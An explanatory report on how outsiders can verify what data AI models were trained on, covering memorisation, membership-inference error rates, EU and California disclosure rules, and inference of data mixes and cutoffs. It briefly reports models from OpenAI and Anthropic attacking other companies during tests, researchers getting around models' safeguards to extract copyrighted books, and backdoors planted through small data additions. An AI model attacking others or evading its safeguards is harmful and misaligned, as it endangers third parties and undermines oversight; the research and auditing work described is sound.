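# Verifying what data an AI model was trained on

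## Training data, claims about it, and the access a verifier has

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consist of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts a large body of examples well. These examples, the training data, shape most of what the model can do. Outsiders often have an interest in what the data contains. A novelist may hold the copyright to some of the text, a private person may be named in it, and a government may want to keep out certain material, such as methods for making a pathogen more dangerous.

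The developer is the organisation that trains a model and makes claims about its training data, and the verifier is whoever checks those claims, whether a regulator, a court's expert, an auditor, a rights holder or a foreign state. Verifiers have had little evidence to work from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, observed that customers and regulators accept developers' accounts on trust and reputation, and that a developer reporting its own data could falsify the report. The EU has since required developers to publish a summary of training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), but developers still fill in the template themselves.

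### Where the data comes from

Developers train a model in stages, with different data in each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for one family of models in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released every dataset and intermediate version along with the finished models. Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web crawls, academic PDFs and similar sources. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage with 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Post-training came last. It began with fine-tuning on example answers, then used pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds.

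The Olmo team also published the pool of 9 trillion tokens that it had collected and cleaned for pre-training, along with the mix of about 6 trillion tokens it trained on. A mix can leave out much of the pool and repeat other parts, so a list of what a developer collected does not show what the model was trained on or how often each part was used.

Commercial developers publish far less, but their EU summaries show that the data comes from many sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), pages gathered by OpenAI's own crawler, material from partnerships and private datasets, conversations of ChatGPT and Codex users who have not opted out, and tasks commissioned from professionals. It also lists synthetic data, which is data generated by models, in this case including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.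 Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, adds commercially licensed datasets, physical texts the company acquired, prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, and data from employees' use of unreleased models. Synthetic data is probably the hardest of these to trace, since distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can pass on material that the new model's developer never held.

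None of this leaves an inventory in the finished model. At each training step the computer takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on each (the loss, ℓ), and moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η · Σ ∇ℓ(x)

Here the sum runs over the examples x in the batch, and η is a small constant that sets the size of the move. The next batch moves the same weights again. The final weights reflect the total of all these moves and contain no separate entry for any single document.

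The weights are too small to hold a full copy of the training data. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the data for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was 23.7 terabytes for pre-training, 600 gigabytes for the middle stages and 180 gigabytes for post-training. At two bytes each, seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, about 1,700 times less than the pre-training data.

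### Memorisation

Models nevertheless retain some specific training text, which is called memorisation. In the plainest case, a person types the opening of a document and the model continues it word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), also describes weaker forms. A model may produce a close paraphrase, produce the passage in only a few of many random attempts, or assign the passage a higher probability than it would have without training on it. This last form, counterfactual memorisation, is closest to what a verifier wants to know, but measuring it directly is expensive because it requires a second model trained without the text.

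Few things affect whether a model memorises a text more than how often the text occurs in the training data. Several works, including *FictionalQA* (2025), call this the best-supported finding in the field. *FictionalQA* adds that larger models memorise more, and after fewer repetitions. Memorisation rises more than proportionally with repetition, and models seldom memorise text that occurs only rarely. Developers therefore delete repeated passages before training, which is called deduplication. In one experiment that Xiong and colleagues cite, a model trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on a deduplicated version. *Hubble* (2025) inserted known texts into the training data of otherwise identical models, with corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and showed that models memorise the same text less strongly when the corpus is larger,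 an effect it calls dilution.

OpenAI states that it deduplicates public datasets, and Anthropic (2026) reports the same practice for Claude Opus 5.5 on its Transparency Hub. Both have ordinary reasons to do so, since deduplication often improves a model, but it also leaves a verifier with less evidence. A personal letter that appears once among ten trillion tokens may leave nothing that an outsider could detect. Models also tend to forget what they saw early in training unless it recurs. Xiong and colleagues cite work on code models that found minimal evidence of memorised reinforcement-learning data, so such data may be among the hardest to detect from outside.

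A word-for-word match proves that the passage was somewhere in the training data, but not that the developer used the book it comes from. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books, and found that memorisation varied enormously between books and between models. Models that had memorised little else of a book could still reproduce its famous passages, which many websites quote.

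### What a verifier may want to check

An inclusion claim is that particular data was used in training, and an exclusion claim is that particular data, or a whole category of data, was not. OpenAI states that it filtered GPT-6 Astra's data for websites with a record of persistent copyright infringement. This is an exclusion claim if read as a promise that no such site remains.

Other claims concern the corpus as a whole. A composition claim gives its make-up, such as how much is code or synthetic text. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who knew this could target tests better, for example at a model trained on many texts about writing cyber exploits. A scale claim gives the amount of data. The EU form asks only for a range, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ticked the highest one for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". A cutoff date is the latest date of collection, and amounts to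 an exclusion claim about everything after it. A completeness claim, that a declaration lists every source, is the most demanding because it excludes everything the list omits, including sources the verifier has never thought of.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) distinguishes inspecting a dataset from proving that a model was trained on it. A developer could hand over a dataset without the forbidden material after training the model on a different one. To verify that forbidden material was excluded from training, a verifier must therefore check both that the material is absent from the dataset and that this dataset was the one used to train the model.

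### Levels of access

What a verifier can check depends on what the developer lets it see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's answers, to some of its internal signals, to all of its internals, and to the records of its development.

Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit and lists as an advantage that the auditor observes the actual system. It is enough to catch a model reciting a protected text, but a verifier has to try more than once, because repeated sampling may recover text that the model's single most likely answer does not contain (*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026). If the model does not recite the text, that proves little about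 whether it was trained on it. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor cannot study a product's output filter separately from the model, so a developer could filter out verbatim passages and leave the model unchanged.

A verifier who can see a language model's output probabilities for every possible next token can compute the model's loss on any chosen passage. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive token in the passage. The verifier can therefore measure weaker forms of memorisation, since a passage can have an unusually low loss even if the model never recites it. Most statistical tests of whether a given text was used in training start from this loss.

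A verifier who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or query limits. They can also train the model further, and Xiong and colleagues describe an attack in which targeted fine-tuning made a model reproduce memorised pre-training text. But the weights contain no list of sources, and what auditors call white-box access usually excludes the training data.

A verifier with access to stored training records does not have to infer the data from its effects. These records, together called a training transcript, include the datasets, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can search the datasets for a name or a book and count tokens, but it still has to establish that the records are genuine. Proof-of-training-data protocols, named by Choi and colleagues, are meant to address this by letting a developer convince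 a verifier that given data produced given weights.

Observing the training run itself would leave the developer less room to rewrite the records afterwards. Reuel and colleagues discuss chips that would return a hash of the data they process, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier could later check this hash against the dataset the developer provides. They add that the necessary firmware does not yet exist for current chips. Observation also has to start before training does, so it is too late for models already in use.

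### Error rates

At most of these levels the verifier relies on a statistical test, which makes mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of the data used in training that the test flags as used. The false positive rate is the share of unused data that it wrongly flags as used. The counts below are invented for illustration and describe two tests, each run on 10,000 documents that a developer used in training and 10,000 that it did not.

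| | Used documents flagged | Unused documents flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average accuracy | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 55% | 99% |
| Loose test | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The loose test is more accurate on average, but it is nearly worthless as grounds for an accusation because two in five of the documents it flags were not used in training. The strict test misses nine in ten of the documents that were used, but its flags are almost always correct.

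In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and held back another 25,000. They then tested a simple method that flags pictures with a low loss as training data. Its average accuracy was 60%, but when they tightened the threshold until it flagged only 0.1% of the unused pictures, it identified none of the training pictures. Even among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the evidence should have been strongest, only 48% were training pictures. They concluded that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and much of the field has followed them.

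A low false positive rate still does not guarantee a sound accusation. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that the recommended measure ignores how rare used data may be among the candidates. If p is the share of candidates that the developer really used, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

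pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The table assumes that half the candidates were in training (p = 1/2). If only one in a thousand had been, the strict test's flags would be right 9% of the time instead of 99%. Carlini and colleagues prefer their measure because it does not depend on p, which the tester often does not know. But a verdict on a particular document requires both the test's two rates and some prior estimate of how likely the document was to have been used.

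### Presence and absence

Showing that a text was absent from the training data is harder than showing that it was present. One good trace of the text can establish that it was in the data, but showing absence requires a complete record of the data or a search that would have found the text had it been there.

A flag from the strict test raises the chance that a document was in training from 50% to 99%. The absence of a flag lowers it only to 47%, because 9,000 of the 18,990 unflagged documents were in fact used. Carlini's loss test correctly classified as "not used" all of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, but the classifier it tested had learned practically all of its training pictures, so a picture it handled badly was almost certainly new to it. A language model trained on trillions of tokens sees most documents only once or twice and learns few of them that well, so a high loss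 is weak evidence that a document was not used.

Access to the training records helps a verifier check claims about the data, but not completely. A verifier could re-run the entire training and compare the results, but Choi and colleagues calculate that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined. Any cheaper check tests only samples, and they accept that it will almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points. Even small additions of data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. Reuel and colleagues list verifying that a model was not trained on a given dataset as an open problem in the field.

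### Who needs to know

A rights holder usually wants to prove that a work was in the training data, and a single well-documented book may be enough to start with. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that the EU summaries exist partly so that people can exercise rights such as copyright. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) classes copyright enforcement as a screening task, in which missing a document is the worse mistake. That fits a publisher searching its catalogue for likely cases, but a false positive does more damage once the publisher accuses a developer in court.

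Many of the people a data protection authority protects appear in the training data only once or twice, and models seldom memorise such rare text. Tests on the model's output will therefore miss most of these people. However, the authority can order a company to produce information, and so can reach stored records that a private claimant can reach only through a court.

States party to an agreement on AI face the hardest verification problem. They would mostly want to check exclusion, for instance that a rival has not trained a model on prohibited weapons data, and one undetected violation could defeat the agreement's purpose. They also have the least reason to believe each other. Choi and colleagues raise the case of countries that build militarily significant systems and distrust one another's statements about them, but their methods assume a verifier that may see the data and the weights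 and will keep them secret, a condition that rivals would find hard to meet.

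## Training data declarations and disclosure templates

The simplest way to learn what a developer trained on is to require it to publish an account. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers both open-source and commercial models. California has a similar law, AB 2013. How useful either declaration is to a verifier depends on how specific it must be and whether anyone can check it.

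### The fields of the EU template

The European Commission issued its template on 24 July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The first part identifies the developer and the model and gives the general size and character of the data, the second lists the sources, and the third describes some of the processing. The template covers data from every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering.

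| Field | What the developer must disclose | What it may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Size and date | One of three size ranges for each type of data, such as text or images, and the latest month of collection | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" datasets, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences, and for which types of data | Licensors, titles and amounts |
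| Other private datasets | Names of datasets that are publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names of datasets that are not publicly known |
| Scraped data | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers, the period of collection, the kinds of site, and the top domains | All other domains, and individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on user data, and from which of its products | Amounts |
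| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that generated it, and information about any others | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description in prose, for example of digitised books or commissioned answers | Titles and amounts |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | How the filters work in detail |

The size ranges are very broad. For text, the developer ticks less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A small model trained on 2 billion tokens would fall in the same range as Olmo 3, which used up to 5.9 trillion.

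Public datasets are collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer must name a dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. This threshold applies to the dataset's size after filtering, and the developer may not split a dataset to get under it. A developer that used 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets above 150 billion tokens. It could describe a collection of 200,000 books in general terms, because at 100,000 tokens each they come to 20 billion tokens.

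The developer must list the top 10% of domains that its own crawlers scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer had scraped ten million domains, its list would omit the nine million that supplied the least content, such as personal blogs. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

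The domain list also leaves out pages that the developer got through Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. A publisher whose site is missing from the list therefore cannot conclude that the developer never trained on its articles. The publisher could search Common Crawl, but if the developer used only part of it, the template requires the developer to disclose only its general approach to selecting that part.

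Developers have to disclose less about data that is not public. For licensed data, the developer states whether it used any and marks the types of content. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the licences because they are parties to them. This is reasonable for a publisher that signed a licence, but it doesn't help an outsider who wants to know what the model was trained on. For user data, the developer states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services. This field doesn't cover data that a customer supplies to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

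The developer names any model on the market that it used to generate synthetic data. If it used other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must describe them and, in some cases, what it knows of their training data. The Commission added this so that a developer could not avoid disclosing a source by passing it through another model, as can happen with distillation.

The processing part mainly covers copyright and illegal content. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining that rights holders can opt out of, and the developer describes how it respected those opt-outs. The developer also describes in general terms how it removed illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist content. No field requires it to state whether it removed lawful but dangerous material, such as detailed virology methods, so the template does little to help a government that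 wants such material kept out.

A company that modifies another developer's model reports only the data it added, and refers to the original model's summary if one exists. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. They may leave gaps where the information is lost or would be too burdensome to retrieve, but must state and justify the gaps.

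### What the AI Office checks

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and require corrections. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, under the Commission's notice, the Office will not assess training data work by work or check whether a developer used specific content. Officials can spot an empty field or a vague description from the form alone, but not an omitted dataset.

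The Office has other ways to learn of an omission. It can act on complaints and on "qualified alerts" from the scientific panel that advises it, according to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, by the law firm WilmerHale. It can also request documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may matter most for training data, since an employee who assembled the data could know of a source that the summary omits.

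### The summaries developers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz studied how well developers were filling in the template. They split it into 242 items, such as whether a summary gives both the developer's name and contact details. They scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important ones. From these scores they calculated a transparency mark, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness mark, which covers whether people can easily find and understand it. One evaluator scored each summary and a second then reviewed the scores with the first, so the marks do not come from two independent readings.

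In January 2026 the researchers first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. A wider search turned up four, mostly for smaller open models. The researchers also scored a document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, which followed a similar structure but which Microsoft did not present as the required summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
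|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The evaluators graded the documentation developers had published and did not inspect any training data, so a clear and complete summary that was false could still earn an A. Bria's summary describes training on licensed data only, which the template lets a developer report by ticking a few boxes, and it scored 100% for transparency on scraped data. The study had no way to test the exclusion claim that Bria scraped nothing.

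The Phi-4 document did not make clear what Microsoft was claiming. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information. The document also omitted the part on user data.

Two of the better summaries left a gap that their developers could not fill alone, because each model was built from an earlier one. SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model, so it had to report only the data it added, which included Polish and EU legal and administrative texts. The data used to train the original model belonged in a summary from Mistral, but the researchers found none. Hugging Face also built SmolLM3-3B from an earlier model, and the SmolLM3-3B summary did not describe that model's data. The researchers assumed that the earlier model predated the duty to publish a summary, but were unsure what the law requires in such cases.

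The large developers' absence was harder to excuse. Google and OpenAI told reporters they were still working out what the rules required. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) suggested that these companies were using a legal grey area, since the duty applied from August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The paper argued that if small open-source teams could complete the form, well-funded companies could too.

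OpenAI has since published a summary for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has published one for Claude Opus 5. Both name sources that outsiders would have struggled to identify, such as the earlier models that generated OpenAI's synthetic data and the physical texts that Anthropic acquired. They give almost no information about amounts, because both companies ticked the highest range for text. The template also does not require Anthropic to list the physical texts, so a novelist who reads the summary still cannot tell whether her book is among them.

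### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it first used them later that month, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August, while an article on the legal site Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that she posted it on the weekend of Saturday 29 August.

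Accounts also differ on how many companies the Commission asked about training data. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and sent separate safety questions to developers of the most advanced models. Boursorama, citing the Commission on 1 September, gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects. *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report from TVN24, gives Virkkunen's own figures of about ten companies on safety and about twenty on copyright and training data. These add up to roughly the Commission's total, so the Commission probably asked closer to twenty companies than thirty about training data.

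The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. TVN24 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among them, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* links the requests to those two companies to incidents in which their models attacked other companies during tests, so they may have received only the safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered the Commission's informal inquiries. If so, a fair number of developers were still not cooperating a year after the duty took effect.

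A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, then a fine if it ignores that too. It also risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and that a request does not in itself establish a breach.

### California's AB 2013

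California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes it as requiring developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material.

OpenAI has made disclosures under both the California and EU laws. Its California statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed third-party datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. OpenAI's EU summary is similar but names Common Crawl and the specific GPT models that generated synthetic data. The EU's prescribed fields seem to have produced more detail than California's general categories, though neither disclosure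 identifies individual works.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged even California's requirement in *xAI v. Bonta*. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, violating the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property without compensation, and compels it to speak, violating the First Amendment. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI appealed. If xAI wins on trade secrets, the court's reasoning could threaten any American law that requires more detail than AB 2013 does. The EU tried to avoid this conflict by having its template require the least detail about the sources that developers most want to keep secret.

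### The value of a declaration

Others can use a developer's declaration against it. The Commission requires summaries to be accurate and in good faith, and a developer that misleads the AI Office in reply to a formal request can be fined for that alone. But a fine deters false statements only if someone can show that they are false, and the Office does not check whether specific content was in the training data. The evidence has to come from a whistleblower, a lawsuit, a data protection authority's order or tests on the model. Some proposals would ease the burden of proof on rights holders by presuming that a developer used their work unless it proves otherwise.

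Some fields contain specific claims that these other methods can check. A tester can check whether the model can answer questions about events after the latest declared collection date. A website's owner can search its server logs for the crawlers the developer named and see whether they kept visiting after the site opted out. A publisher that finds its own domain on the list needs no statistical test to show that the developer trained on content from its site, because the developer has admitted it.

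Categorical statements are the most useful to a verifier, because a single counterexample can refute them. If a developer declared that it had trained a model only on licensed data, and the model recited a long passage from an unlicensed book, the developer would need to explain why, although the passage might have come from a licensed work that quoted it. A phrase like "publicly available internet sources" is compatible with almost anything a tester might find. Developers therefore have a reason to be vague even when they have nothing to hide, and Orr points out that copyright litigation strengthens that reason.

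Orr's main objection would remain even if the disclosures were much more detailed. A list of sources does not show why a developer chose them, how its crawlers selected pages, or what the developer discarded. These choices affect whose writing a model is trained on. Research that Orr cites found that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. Developers make many such decisions ad hoc and afterwards describe them as an orderly process, which makes them harder to contest. He compares the results to "transparency theater", a term he takes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

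The Commission left these choices out on purpose. According to its notice, the template preserves the confidentiality of "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". This omission matters little for inclusion claims, where a rights holder needs to know only whether her book was used, but it matters much more for exclusion claims. Two developers could both write that they removed illegal content with an automated classifier, even if one discarded anything doubtful and the other discarded only the most obvious cases. To tell them apart, a verifier would need each classifier's settings and a sample of what it let through.

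## Inferring a closed model's data mix, scale and cutoff from outside

The EU form gives one broad range for the amount of text, one date, and almost nothing about the proportions of different kinds of data. An outsider can estimate some of this without the developer's help from the model's tokenizer, its answers to questions about events with known dates, and the passages it can recite.

### The mix of languages and code

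Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Most developers build this program with a method called byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, roughly single letters in English. The method counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds this join, called a merge, to a list. It repeats these steps until there are as many distinct tokens as the developer wants.

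Developers often publish a closed model's tokenizer because customers need it to estimate the cost of a query. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of a tokenizer's merges depends on the text the developer used to build it. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that would hardly rank so high without a lot of computer code in the text.

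Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English text and Python code in unknown proportions, with α as the share of Python. The verifier takes samples of equal size from each and counts how often certain pairs occur. These counts are invented:

| Pair | English sample | Python sample |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 10 |
| space + space | 0 | 40 |
| th + e (exists only after t + h has merged) | 18 | 4 |

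If the first merge on the list is t + h, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture as the double space:

30(1 − α) + 10α ≥ 40α, so α ≤ 1/2

If the second merge is the double space, it must have been at least as common as th + e:

40α ≥ 18(1 − α) + 4α, so α ≥ 1/3

Two merges are enough to put Python's share between a third and a half. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges or more, and each merged pair must have been more common than every other pair in the text at that step. Each comparison gives an inequality, and together they limit the possible proportions to a narrow range. Hayase and colleagues solve the inequalities with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under many linear constraints. The verifier's samples are not the developer's actual text, so some inequalities will conflict, and the program chooses the proportions that violate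 them least.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was over 1 point, because the five kinds share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages rose to nearly 2 points when the researchers built the tokenizers from web pages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles. A verifier will rarely know how well its own samples match the developer's text.

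Hayase and colleagues estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text that was 99% English, GPT-3.5's on text that was 63% code, and GPT-4o's on text that was 39% non-English. A developer can train the model on a different mix from the tokenizer. For Meta's first LLaMA model, the method gave 23% books and 11% web pages for the tokenizer, while Meta reported about 4.5% books and 82% web crawls for the model. The researchers suspect that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books because books use more standard vocabulary.

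Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used the same one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so inferring the data mix from the tokenizer would give the same answer for both models, however much their training data differed. Meta copied that tokenizer's 100,000 merges into Llama 3's and added 27,744 of its own. The method also misses small categories of data. A few thousand virology papers among trillions of tokens would not change which token pairs are most common, so a tokenizer cannot be used to show that a developer excluded them.

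### The cutoff date

Developers usually state a single cutoff, which may mean the end of the training data or the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given February 2025 as the limit of the same model's reliable knowledge. Both dates can be right, because people keep writing about events for months afterwards, so the most recent events are thinly covered when collection stops.

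A model's real cutoff can also differ between the sources in its training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well various models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version it matches best. This test requires the model's output probabilities, so it mostly suits models with public weights.

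Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, did best on versions of Wikipedia pages from March 2020, the month the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. But the RedPajama model did best on versions from mid-2019, even though its data included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from before 2023. New web crawls pick up many old copies of a page, and deduplication often misses copies that differ only in details such as citation numbers.

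The same study found that the FalconRW model predicted Wikipedia articles well, and versions from around January 2020 best, even though its developers had removed every page hosted on Wikipedia's own site. Its training data contained copies of the articles from other websites. A developer that truthfully says it excluded a domain may therefore still have trained on much of that domain's text.

A tester with only black-box access can estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about the news. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have reliably answered beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death. They put the questions in date order, scored each model's answers, and used an algorithm to find where the scores dropped. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, close to the stated cutoff of November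 2024. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it came in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff they list. When they asked gpt-oss-120b for its own cutoff, it answered September 2021, so a model's own account is a poor guide.

Some models' scores fell twice. Claude Sonnet 4's fell in February 2023 and again in December 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two dates may reflect different stages of training. However, in their results, scores also fell in February 2023 for at least a dozen models from nine developers. It is more likely that the questions became harder then, or that news coverage on the web changed, than that so many developers changed their training data in the same month.

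For *FinCutBench*, Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's scores with a curve that starts level, falls, and levels out again, and took the first month at the lower level as the model's boundary. To measure how certain each boundary is, they recalculated it on 1,000 random resamples of the questions.

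| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | None listed | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |
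| Qwen3.5-4B | None listed | No drop found | None |

If GPT-6 Astra's data ended on 30 April, its scores should have dropped in May, but the boundary came in June. Some later material may have reached it in post-training. Li and colleagues caution that some facts circulate before their official publication, so a one-month gap is not enough to call the stated date false. Sol's gap is longer, but the range for its boundary reaches back to March, about where its stated date would put it. The smallest Qwen model scored too low throughout for a drop to show.

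Models can also give outdated answers about things they have newer data on. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform and found that most of those that had learned the new map still gave the old one when asked a plain question. Asking a model about recent events can therefore refute a stated cutoff but not confirm it. If a model with no web access reliably answers unpredictable questions about events after that cutoff, its developer must have used later data, but a model that answers them badly may also have been trained on later data that had little effect.

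### Extracting memorised text

Tokenizers and dated questions provide little evidence about individual works. To check for a particular work, the verifier can try to make the model recite it. Carlini and other researchers first did this in 2020 with GPT-2, and confirmed 600 passages from its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) then measured memorisation across three families of models. In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly.

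Outside researchers can't compare a closed model's output with its training data if they don't have that data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead compared the output with a large collection of public text and counted exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They got an early version of ChatGPT to produce such matches, the longest just over 4,000 characters.

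Recent studies have recovered whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from only a short opening passage. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models on 13 books for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

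The models rarely reproduced a book perfectly, so Ahmed and colleagues needed a rule for what counts as a match. They joined matching stretches separated by a few differing words, and kept only those with at least 100 matching words in the same order as the book. The share of the book in these long stretches is their measure of success. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of requesting the text |
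|---|---|---|---|
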